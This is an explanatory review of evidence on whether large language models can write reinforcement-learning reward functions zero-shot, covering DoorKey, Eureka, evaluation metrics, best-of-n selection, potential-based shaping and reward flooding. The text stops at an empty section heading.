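# Zero-shot reward writing by large language models: the evidence that it fails on complex and unfamiliar tasks

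## What it means for a language model to write a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. After each action the agent receives a number, and it learns to maximize the total of these numbers. The code that computes the number is the reward function. Specialists have traditionally written reward functions by hand, which is slow. Since 2023 researchers have used large language models to write them. The model takes a description of the task and returns a reward function as a short piece of Python.

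A common claim is that language models fail at writing reward functions zero-shot, meaning from the task description alone, with no example rewards and no results from training. The rewards supposedly get worse as tasks become more complex or less like the model's own training data.

### Reinforcement learning in one small task

MiniGrid is a collection of simple grid worlds that researchers use to test learning algorithms. In its DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. *Door Key*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the task, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. DoorKey does not use "drop" or "done". The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid, with three numbers per cell for the kind of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked.

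The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of five things, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states; a DoorKey state records where the agent, key, door and goal are, and whether the door is locked. A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards

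G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that comes sixty steps later is multiplied by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner.

DoorKey's own reward is sparse. An agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that finishes in 60 of 600 allowed steps gets 0.91. Everything else, including picking up the key and opening the door, earns zero. This reward is hard to learn from because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. Until it happens to get the key, open the door and reach the goal in a single episode, every policy it tries has a return of zero, and it has no basis for preferring one to another.

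Reward shaping is the standard remedy: add intermediate rewards, say 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. The trouble is that the agent now maximises the new total, and the best policy for the new total may not be the best policy for the task. Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 a kind of shaping that avoids this. Give every state a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising it is, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

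whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, and what remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential zero, that leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent did, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Most shaping in practice uses plain bonuses without this structure. That includes the rewards in Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, who point out that their models' functions carry no such guarantee.

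### What the model receives and what it returns

The prompt has to name the quantities that the reward code may use. Without the key's name in the environment's code, for example, a model cannot write a reward for holding it. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) supplies a one-sentence instruction and an outline of the environment as Python classes. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) supplies extracts from the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. For DoorKey, Wang and colleagues use two prompts, both zero-shot. The basic prompt contains a task description, a short summary of the interface and some design constraints. The other is much fuller, listing every action by number, every channel of the observation and every available field, along with warnings about typical mistakes.

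What comes back is a function that the training program calls after every step. Here is an invented one for DoorKey, in the format that Wang and colleagues use:

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    shaped = reward                      # start from the sparse reward
    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("had_key"):
        shaped += 0.2                    # first time the agent holds the key
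        state["had_key"] = True
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"] and not state.get("door_open"):
        shaped += 0.3                    # first time the door opens
        state["door_open"] = True
    return shaped, state
```

The `info` dictionary holds readable facts about the step that just happened. The variable `state` is a scratchpad that lasts for one episode, not the state in the sense above, and it keeps each bonus from recurring. Without the check on `had_key`, an agent that carried the key for 500 steps would collect 100 in bonuses, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding.

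Most systems check that the code runs before training starts. Xie and colleagues return syntax and runtime errors to the model until the errors stop, and Wang and colleagues allow up to three retries. A function repaired this way still counts as zero-shot, because the feedback covers only whether the program executes, not what an agent would learn from the reward.

In zero-shot use, the language model's part ends there, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the function. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares this step to compiling, since training turns the program the model wrote into the weights of a network that controls the robot.

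### Zero-shot, few-shot, best-of-several and iterative use

Few-shot use changes only the prompt, which also contains reward functions from other tasks. Xie and colleagues keep a library of verified rewards and, after removing the expert solution to the new task, retrieve the one whose instruction most resembles that task. They call this "few-shot", but much of machine learning would call it one-shot because they retrieve a single example. Wang and colleagues use "one-shot" for a single call with no examples, which is zero-shot. Because papers use these labels differently, it is safer to look at what the prompt contained.

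In best-of-several use, the model writes several candidates independently. The researchers train a policy on each, compare the policies by a fitness score (a measure of real success, such as how often the agent reaches the goal), and keep the best one. In Wang and colleagues' version on MiniGrid, three candidates each get a trial of 500 episodes, and the best then gets a full 3,000. Each candidate is written zero-shot, but the choice among them depends on training results. Someone who calls a model once and uses the result cannot make that choice, so a best-of-sixteen score can be a poor guide to what they should expect.

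In iterative refinement, the model receives the training results and revises its reward function. In the DoorKey experiments, the follow-up prompt contains the previous code, the success rate, the mean reward and a list of suspected faults. The feedback can also come from a person who has watched videos of the trained agent, as in Text2Reward. Many systems combine revision with selection. Eureka, for example, draws sixteen candidates in each of five rounds and repeats the search five times, producing up to 400 reward functions for one task.

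Jena and colleagues give a useful test for distinguishing revision from selection, though they wrote it for the related problem of language models that write robot control code. Under their test, repeatedly repairing one program is feedback, while keeping several programs, running them and choosing among them is search. Asking a model repeatedly without comparing its answers counts as neither feedback nor search.

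*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses "zero-shot" in another sense. In its method, the model writes the reward in a single pass with no feedback on the new task, but the prompt includes a causal map that the researchers distilled from many training runs on other tasks. The common claim about zero-shot reward writing concerns models that work without such a map.

### Writing a reward function and acting as one

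A language model can also supply rewards directly, by judging what the agent did. In their survey, Schoepp and colleagues distinguish writing a reward function from serving as a reward model or helping to train one. As an example of direct judgement, they cite 2023 work by Kwon and colleagues, who gave a language model a description of the desired behaviour and a text summary of an episode, and used its yes or no as the reward. For DoorKey, the model would read "the agent picked up the key, then walked in circles" and answer no.

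Reward code can be inspected and always gives the same output for the same input, but it can only use quantities that the environment exposes as variables. A model that judges behaviour directly can also use descriptions or images, but its judgements are harder to audit and it has to run throughout training. It is also much slower. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) puts a single GPT-4 call at one to ten seconds, against microseconds for a simple reward function. A run of 3,000 episodes with 300 steps each needs 900,000 rewards, which would take more than ten days at one second apiece if the model scored every step in turn. The claim about zero-shot failure concerns models that write reward code, so evidence about models as judges does not settle it.

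### Three claims in one

The common claim runs together three statements that could be true or false separately:

1. The quality of zero-shot rewards falls as tasks become more complex.
2. The quality of zero-shot rewards falls as tasks become less familiar to the model.
3. The shortfall belongs to zero-shot use, and not to language models as such.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) makes a version of the claim about complexity. It argues that earlier systems treat a task as a single whole and ignore its stages, and so produce complicated reward functions that need human feedback or extensive search to get right. The paper offers this as motivation for its own method, which splits a task into short subtasks, not as a measured result. The effect of complexity is hard to measure because a task can be harder for the agent without being harder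 for whoever writes the reward. For example, the invented function above applies unchanged to all DoorKey sizes from 5×5 to 16×16, so if success drops on the largest grid, the cause may be that the agent has further to search. A fair test therefore needs to compare the language model's reward with another on the same tasks, ideally one that a competent person wrote. The results count against the language model only if the gap between the two widens with complexity.

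Familiarity is even harder to establish, because companies rarely publish what their models were trained on. *RF-Agent* (2026) raises the possibility that the training data may include common reward functions, so it adds two newly designed tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant". In one, the Ant must lie on its back with its feet in the air; in the other, it must run to a checkpoint and return. Inventing tasks is the natural way to test for familiarity, but a new task can still resemble a published one. Xie and colleagues had already used lying down as an Ant task in 2023, in a different simulator, and their paper included the generated reward code. The checkpoint task also has two stages, whereas plain running has one, so a poor result on it could be evidence for either of the first two statements.

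Testing the statement about zero-shot use requires a different experiment, one that keeps the task and the model fixed and changes only the examples, the number of candidates or the feedback. If the rewards become good, the model was capable of writing them and the problem was the single unaided attempt. If they stay bad, the limit may lie in the model, the information that the environment exposes or the learning algorithm. A richer description of the interface can also improve a reward without any examples or feedback, in which case the original failure was due to the prompt rather than to zero-shot use.

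### Two views of where this is going

Su, Sun and Yu take the optimistic position that "the paradigm of manual reward engineering is approaching obsolescence" and expect people to state objectives in ordinary language instead. They argue that turning an intention into weighted numerical terms loses much of what the person meant, while a language model brings general knowledge of, for example, what efficient collaboration looks like. They add that a sentence such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" still applies when the number of robots goes from 2 to 20, whereas hand-tuned weights do not.

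Su and colleagues wrote a position paper, mainly about teams of agents, where they say direct demonstrations remain limited. They only propose the experiments that would test their thesis. They also concede that models can write plausible rewards that are wrong or unsafe, and that an instruction like "agents should cooperate" has several readings. Their evidence is a bigger problem for the present question. They cite Eureka's "zero-shot success" as a sign of generality, but Eureka is zero-shot only in the sense that its prompt contains no example rewards. The finished rewards come from the search through hundreds of candidates described above, so they cannot show that a first attempt is good enough.

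Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that, for sparse-reward tasks with clear subgoals, reward design by language models is better understood as debugging than as generation. In their account, first drafts go wrong in a few recurring ways, and the useful work is finding out which problem has occurred and fixing it. They limit this claim to tasks whose environments expose meaningful variables, and to a single training algorithm. Yang and colleagues are also wary of unguided drafts, because language models choose reward terms that sound related to the task but may not contribute to success. They propose giving the model better knowledge before it writes, rather than correcting its draft afterwards as Wang and colleagues suggest.

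The optimists accept that drafts need correcting. Su and colleagues count automatic revision among the main strengths of the approach, so much of the disagreement is about how far anyone can trust a reward function before an agent has trained on it.

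## How researchers measure a written reward function

The obvious way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. But the resulting score depends on much more than the reward, and two papers can both report "zero-shot success" after measuring quite different things.

### From code to score

Ma and colleagues take their statement of the problem from work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2010. Write R for the reward function, 𝒜 for the learning algorithm and F for the fitness function, which gives a trained policy its fitness score. The aim is to find the R with the highest value of

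F(𝒜(R)).

F scores the trained policy, not the reward code, so the score also depends on the training algorithm 𝒜, including its settings and the length of training.

Researchers first check that the code runs. Wang and colleagues execute each function on dummy inputs in a sandbox that allows only basic operations. Passing this check shows little more than that the code does not crash, since a function that rewards the wrong action can also run without errors. First attempts do not always pass. Ma and colleagues found at least one function that ran in every batch of sixteen, which is a modest standard. Results also depend on how a study treats code that never passes. In some secondary comparisons, Wang and colleagues average over nine runs instead of ten because a reward function failed validation, but someone who needed a working reward would count the missing run as a failure.

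Researchers then train an agent with the reward. The network's starting weights and the agent's exploration are partly random, so they repeat the training with several random seeds (the numbers that fix those chance events). Ma and colleagues train on each final reward five times with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. They save the policy at ten points during each run, take the highest fitness among the ten, and average the five maxima. *RF-Agent* follows the same procedure. Wang and colleagues instead average over the last 100 training episodes. A policy that learns the task and later forgets it scores well by the first method but badly by the second. Taking the maximum also inflates the score when measurements are noisy. If a policy's true fitness never changed and each reading had independent, normally distributed error, the best of ten readings would average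 about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

Seeds represent different things in different studies. In Wang and colleagues' one-shot tests, each of the ten seeds has its own newly written reward function, so the results estimate how well another new one would do, and their spread includes differences between the functions. Ma and colleagues' five final runs all use one reward function that a search has already selected, so they estimate how good that function is. Wang and colleagues' design is more relevant to the claim about zero-shot writing.

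It is also noisier. On DoorKey-8×8, one-shot rewards reach an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest spread possible for percentages, so most runs ended near 0% or 100% rather than near the average. With ten seeds, the standard error is 47.3/√10, or about 15 points, so the true average could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 90%.

People also have to write the fitness function. *RF-Agent* lists the Kettle task, in which two simulated hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch between fitness and what people wanted when they measured a running humanoid's fitness by its speed. They asked twenty people to compare videos, and a large majority preferred a slightly slower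 runner, trained on a reward that a person had helped to revise, over the one trained on the best automatically found reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object to relying on such fitness functions because a measure of success for a new or vaguely defined task may be as hard to write as the reward. Their system has language models derive the measures from a description of the task. This saves work, but a model that misunderstands the task could make the same mistake in both the reward and its test. A fitness function from an independent source is much safer for testing whether models write bad rewards.

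### What a low score can mean

When an agent trained on a model-written reward fails, researchers can attribute the failure to the reward only if a different reward works with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. On DoorKey-8×8, the hand-written reward in Wang and colleagues' study brought all ten seeds to 100%, so the shortfall of the one-shot rewards there can be attributed to the rewards themselves.

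In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. One-shot rewards reach 0.7% and the hand-written reward reaches 0.8%, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the language model is bad at writing rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward shaping alone cannot solve the task. That may go too far, because other rewards can outperform a hand-written one. On their KeyCorridor task, the hand-written reward gets only 29.2%, while model-written rewards revised after feedback average 86.7%.

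Differences in training length can mislead just as badly. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to balance and move forward. With its default reward, it earns an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. With one-shot rewards, it earns 485 after 1,000 episodes, which is slightly more than the default earns in the same number of episodes but only about half of what the default earns in 1,600.

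The algorithm's settings are a subtler problem. Ma and colleagues use the PPO settings that came with the benchmark tasks, which the tasks' designers had tuned to make the human-written rewards work. They also point out that the same reward can perform very differently under other settings. Some of the gap between a language model's reward and a human-written one could therefore come from using settings tuned for the human-written one.

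Comparing the reward that the agent collected with its fitness helps researchers find the cause of a failure. If the reward is high and the fitness low, the algorithm worked but the reward function encouraged the wrong behavior. If both are low, the reward may be too weak, the algorithm may be unsuited to the task, or training may have stopped too early, and researchers cannot tell which from the reward and fitness curves.

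### The human-normalised score

Fitness comes in different units. For the Ant it is forward speed, for a robot hand it is the number of times in a row that the hand turns an object to a target angle, and for a cabinet task it is the share of attempts in which the door opens. To average over such tasks, researchers rescale each result:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / (human − sparse)

"Human" is the fitness reached with the benchmark's own hand-written reward. "Sparse" is the fitness reached by training directly on the fitness function, though that function isn't always sparse, since the Ant task rewards distance covered at every step. A score of 0 means the method did no better than sparse, and 1 means it did as well as the human reward. Ma and colleagues divide by the absolute value of (human − sparse), which matters only when the human reward does worse than the sparse one. Without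 the absolute value, a method that beat both would then get a negative score.

*RF-Agent* reports results for Eureka with GPT-4o writing the rewards. The seven tasks come from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs robot training on graphics processors. The last column shows the formula's results for the published averages.

| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
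| Anymal (four-legged robot) | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadcopter | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| AllegroHand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| ShadowHand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |

For the Ant, the calculation is (5.77 − 0.14) / (6.75 − 0.14) = 0.85. For FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet door, it is (0.52 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04) = 6.86. Eureka's rewards average 2.00 over all seven tasks, where 1.00 would match the human rewards, but FrankaCabinet accounts for almost half of the total. Without it the average is 1.19, and the median of all seven is 1.04.

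The cabinet's score is so large because the human reward barely works there, so the formula divides by only 0.07. That denominator is also very uncertain. The human result of 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.07 over five seeds, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. If the human reward had scored 0.14 instead, the cabinet's score would drop from 6.86 to 4.8 and the average from 2.00 to about 1.7, even with the same language-model reward.

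The cabinet door task also accounts for most of the difference between models in Eureka's published average. That average is 0.63 when GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, writes the rewards, and about three times as high when the larger model does. On the other six tasks, the average rises from 0.83 to 1.19.

Counting wins avoids dividing by a small number but ignores how large each win is. The count also depends on whether ties are included. Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In the body of the paper, Eureka matches or beats the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. The total is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties.

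### One draft or the best of sixteen

If a single candidate works with probability p, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reward function a model writes has an independent probability p = 0.1 of working, the probability that at least one of n = 16 works is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. The model can therefore produce a working reward on about four tasks out of five, provided that someone trains a policy on every candidate and keeps the best.

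| Chance that one draft works | 1 draft | Best of 3 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 81% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula closely fits one published result. Wang and colleagues' one-shot rewards succeed 58.3% of the time on DoorKey-8×8, and that figure can be used as p because most runs end near 0% or 100%. The formula then predicts 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%, for the best of three, and they measured 92.3%.

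The table implies that selecting the best of many drafts hides the early part of a decline in success as tasks get more complex, then makes the later part look sudden. Suppose that harder tasks cut the success rate of a single draft from 50% to 10%. A study that used one draft per task would show the full drop, but one that reported the best of 32 would show a drop of about three points, which might suggest that complexity hardly matters. If the single-draft rate then fell from 10% to 1%, the success rate for the best of 16 would fall from 81% to 15%.

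By contrast, it is strong evidence when even the best of many candidates fails. If sixteen independent candidates all fail, the chance p that a single candidate succeeds is probably below 17% (at 95% confidence). One failed draft rules out very few values of p.

Researchers do not always report the number of drafts prominently. Yang and colleagues measure the effort each method takes in rounds of search, and they count their zero-shot methods as zero rounds, even though those methods generate sixteen candidates per task before any evaluation. Training on all sixteen adds nothing to the count. Wang and colleagues' one-shot results come from single drafts, so the two sets of results would not be comparable even if the tasks were the same. The number of drafts matters because, in Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments, the average candidate fails and finding a good one takes several runs.

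A second problem with selection is that the candidate with the best trial score owes that score partly to luck, so the score overstates its quality. Ma and colleagues and *RF-Agent* both deal with this by training with the winning reward again on five seeds. Retraining does not help if the reward exploits a gap in the fitness function, since the same function is used to pick the winner and to grade it.

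### Scoring a reward without training

Testing a reward function by training on it takes a lot of computation. In Yang and colleagues' setting, one round of candidates takes about an hour on eight data-centre graphics processors. Researchers can use less computation by running the reward function over recordings of behaviour that people have already labelled and checking whether it gives higher rewards to the good ones.

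Yang and colleagues did this with a physical robot. People steered it by remote control through three tasks, and the researchers kept recordings of 25 successes and 25 failures for each task. They computed the average reward per time step for each recording, then compared every success with every failure, which makes 625 pairs per task. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher average. It equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and random guessing gives 50%. For lifting a pot with two arms, the unaided model's reward scored 47.9%.

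The 625 pairs come from only 50 recordings, so the test is less precise than the number of pairs suggests. With 25 successful and 25 failed recordings, a reward that cannot distinguish success from failure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The unaided model's 62.5% on picking up a cube could therefore be due to chance.

High pairwise accuracy doesn't prove that a reward is good either, because it doesn't measure whether an agent can learn from the reward. DoorKey's original sparse reward would score 100%, since only successful recordings receive any reward, yet agents trained on it for 3,000 episodes solve the 8×8 grid 2.3% of the time. Pairwise accuracy also covers only the kinds of failure in the recordings, and a person who fumbles a pot does not behave like an agent that has had millions of training steps in which to find loopholes. Averaging the reward over time hides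 the loophole created by a bonus for every step. The bonus gives longer episodes a higher total reward, but it raises every recording's per-step average by the same amount.

Another approach compares two reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best-known distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes from each reward whatever potential-based shaping could have added, then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Two rewards that differ only in scale or in potential-based shaping favour the same policies, so their distance should be 0, and it is. The distance also bounds regret, the return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted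 how well the trained policies did, even in environments other than the one where the reward was learned.

EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, so it can give weight to transitions that never occur. A later distance, DARD, accounts for the dynamics but came without a proven regret bound. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that use the dynamics and have proven regret bounds. In the paper's experiments, these distances track worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD.

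All these distances need a true reward to compare with, which limits their use here. If the true reward is the sparse one, the sparse reward has a perfect distance of 0, even though agents can hardly learn from it. The regret bounds concern optimal policies, but the practical problem with DoorKey is that training never gets near an optimal policy. Researchers could compare with a human-written reward instead, but Ma and colleagues found evidence against this. On the Isaac Gym tasks, Eureka's rewards that outperformed the human ones were mostly only weakly correlated with them, and a few of the correlations were negative. The correlation also fell as tasks got harder. Researchers who measured quality by closeness to the human reward could therefore conclude that model-written rewards get worse with difficulty, even when the robots trained on them perform well.

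### Borrowed tasks

Reward writing does not seem to have a benchmark of its own, so researchers borrow tasks built to test learning algorithms. Ma and colleagues used nine tasks from Isaac Gym and twenty from Bi-DexHands, a collection for pairs of simulated hands. Three years later, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) tested a new method on the same 29 tasks. *RF-Agent* used seventeen tasks from the two collections, and Yang and colleagues used the twenty from Bi-DexHands.

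The borrowed tasks are convenient because they come with a human-written reward and a fitness function. But nobody arranged them by how hard their rewards are to write, or kept any of them secret. They are also all robot simulations whose code exposes exact positions and speeds, so they cannot test how well a model writes a reward when the quantity it needs is missing.

### What counts as complex

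To test whether rewards get worse as tasks become more complex, researchers need a way to rank tasks by complexity, but each of the usual methods measures something slightly different.

Wang and colleagues list the number of subgoals each task has in sequence. DoorKey has three (key, door, goal) and UnlockPickup has four. The count depends on what the person counting treats as a subgoal. They count one subgoal for MultiRoom-N6, where the agent must cross six rooms, and also one for reaching a target with a simple two-jointed arm. No method in the study scores above 0.5% on MultiRoom-N6, while every method scores at least 65% on the arm task.

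The number of state dimensions is easier to agree on. In *RF-Agent*'s list, it ranges from 21 for the Quadcopter to 211 for the ShadowHand and about 400 for the two-handed tasks. But AllegroHand and ShadowHand have the same goal, turning an object to a target angle, and the same fitness function, even though AllegroHand has 88 dimensions and ShadowHand has 211. The extra dimensions make the hand harder to control but may add nothing to what the reward has to express. The measure also barely distinguishes the two-handed tasks, since the ten in the list all have between 398 and 428 dimensions.

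A longer horizon, meaning more steps before success, mostly makes the task harder for the agent. In DoorKey, enlarging the grid from 5×5 to 8×8 cuts success under the sparse reward from 99.8% to 2.3%. A longer horizon can also make the reward harder to write, because a small per-step bonus that is harmless in a short episode may add up to more than the final reward in a long one.

The remaining option is to rank tasks by success under the human-written reward, as *RF-Agent* does when it splits its two-handed tasks into "expert-easy" and "expert-hard". This takes the learning algorithm into account, but a low score can mean either a hard task or a poor human reward. If the human reward is poor, the language model can match it more easily, so the gap between model and human may shrink on the tasks labelled hard, where the claim predicts it will grow.

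A more direct measure would be the number of variables and separate terms that a working reward needs. But researchers can count these only after somebody has written a working reward, and even then a simpler one may exist.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The simplest argument that a task is unfamiliar to a model is based on dates. Ma and colleagues reasoned that GPT-4 had probably seen little about their two benchmarks, because its training data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around then or later. Even in 2023 this was only partly convincing, because making robots called Ant and Humanoid run had been a standard task in OpenAI's Gym collection since 2016. The argument no longer holds for current models, because the benchmarks have been public for years and Ma and colleagues also said they would publish the rewards that Eureka had generated for them.

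Yang and colleagues build their causal map from fourteen of the two-handed tasks and test on the other six, which they call unseen. That label can be misleading because, although the six are new to the map, the language model that writes the rewards may well have been trained on text about them, since all twenty tasks belong to the same public collection.

Newly invented tasks are better for testing whether a model can write a reward it hasn't memorized, but they have no human-written reward. Researchers must write one themselves or go without the comparison that helps show whether an agent failed because of a bad reward or a hard task. Changing the rules of a known task preserves more of the original. For example, researchers could require the DoorKey agent to close the door behind it. A model that reproduces the usual DoorKey reward instead of following the description would then omit the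 term for closing the door. Because the extra step could also make the task harder, a fair test needs a second altered version that is equally long but more conventional.

Renaming variables does not change how hard the task is for the agent. If `carrying_type` becomes `v17`, a model can no longer match the code to its training data, but the name also no longer shows what the variable holds. A drop in reward quality after renaming is therefore evidence about familiarity only if the prompt explains every new name.

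## Why reward code written without feedback fails

A reward function can run without errors, refer to every stage of the task and still train an agent to do something else. Part of the explanation is mathematical and predates language models. The rest comes from researchers who read generated reward code after it failed.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because its bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does. The bonus for a move from s to s′ is

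F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent walks around a loop of n steps and returns to s, its discounted bonuses add up to −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). This sum is never positive if the potential Φ is never negative, so the agent cannot gain total bonus by going in circles.

For DoorKey, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 while the agent carries the key, 0.5 once the door is open and 0 when the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198 to the reward, and dropping it again subtracts 0.2. Opening the door adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295, and reaching the goal subtracts 0.5. The agent gets the bonuses early, when they help it learn, and the penalties cancel them by the end.

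*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, in episodes of finite length, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if every final state has zero potential. Otherwise, an agent that gets a bonus for picking up a key keeps part of it if the episode ends while it holds the key. If the condition is met, the potential can be badly wrong, or change during training, without changing the best policy.

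Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the circling problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collected the progress reward on every lap. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted reward when the cyclist rode away from the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any other form of bonus there are tasks in which it changes the best policy. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can do this. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in 20 steps, and a detour to pick up a useless key takes ten more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the direct route is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. With a one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key, collected at step 10, the detour is worth 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99³⁰, or 0.92, so the best policy is now to take the detour. The same bonus is much less dangerous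 in DoorKey, where every route to the goal requires the key.

Language models rarely write potential-based rewards. Wang and colleagues note that their models' functions leave out the discount correction and sometimes include other terms, such as penalties for standing still. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism of Text2Reward and Eureka, and adds that such rewards change the best policy in practice when the model gets the specification wrong. It bases this claim on work by Booth and colleagues on trial-and-error reward design, which came out before either system and so is not direct evidence about rewards written by language models.

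The paper argues that any system using feedback from language models should either adopt the potential-based form or justify departing from it. This is sensible where a correct sparse reward already exists, as in DoorKey. But the theorem guarantees only that the bonuses leave the best policy under the existing reward unchanged, so that reward must already be correct. In Eureka the model writes the whole reward, so someone would first have to supply a success signal to which the bonuses could be added. Even when the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, an agent may never find it. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) notes that potential-based shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up.

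### Reward flooding

Wang and colleagues read reward functions that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written from their basic prompt. They repeatedly found misreadings of the environment's interface and reward flooding, in which small repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

In their clearest case, a function for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for every forward step. That looks harmless next to a goal reward of up to 1. But the study discounts at γ = 0.99, so an agent that walked forward forever would collect

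0.02 + 0.02γ + 0.02γ² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,

which is twice the most that the goal can pay.

Reaching the goal also ends the episode, and the bonuses with it. Write V for the value of walking forever and R for the goal reward. An agent that walks for t steps and then reaches the goal gets about

(1 − γᵗ)V + γᵗR = V − γᵗ(V − R),

which is less than V whenever R is less than V. With V = 2, an agent that finishes in 60 of 600 allowed steps has R = 0.91 and a total of about 1.40, compared with 2 for never finishing. (The time limit hardly matters, since the discounted bonuses after step 600 would add only about 0.005.) An agent that does finish also earns more by finishing late than by finishing early.

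In practice, an agent can't walk forward on every step because rooms have walls, and it gets no bonus for turning. A lap around a 3×3 block of squares takes eight forward steps and four turns, so the agent gets the bonus on two thirds of its steps. V falls to about 1.33, which is still more than the reward for reaching the goal.

The arithmetic above describes the best possible policy. Wang and colleagues observed that the trained agent walked in circles collecting the bonus and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes. This closely matches the arithmetic, but only for one reward function. Part of the failure may also have a simpler explanation. The agent earns the bonus from its first forward step and reaches the goal only rarely, by luck, so it would probably learn to keep walking before it learned to reach the goal, even if the goal were worth slightly more.

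Setting V equal to R gives a limit for bonuses of this kind. At γ = 0.99, a per-step bonus must stay below 0.01 to be worth less than a goal reward of 1, and at γ = 0.999 it must stay below 0.001. A per-step bonus of 0.005 is therefore safe at γ = 0.99 but worth five times the goal reward at γ = 0.999. A language model cannot work out the limit from a task description that leaves out γ.

Flooding does not always prevent learning. Another first draft for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, and 0.01 for each step of holding the key. The per-step rewards would be worth up to 1 to an agent that held the key forever, the same as the best possible goal reward. In a trial of 500 episodes, the agent still reached the goal 29% of the time.

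Per-step bonuses are sometimes appropriate. The default reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, gives points at every step for forward speed and for staying up, which makes sense because the task has no finish line. The same pattern causes problems in tasks where success ends the episode. Per-step penalties can cause the opposite problem. If walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, an agent that loses 0.02 per step and has not yet found the goal does better by walking into the lava.

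### Misread interfaces

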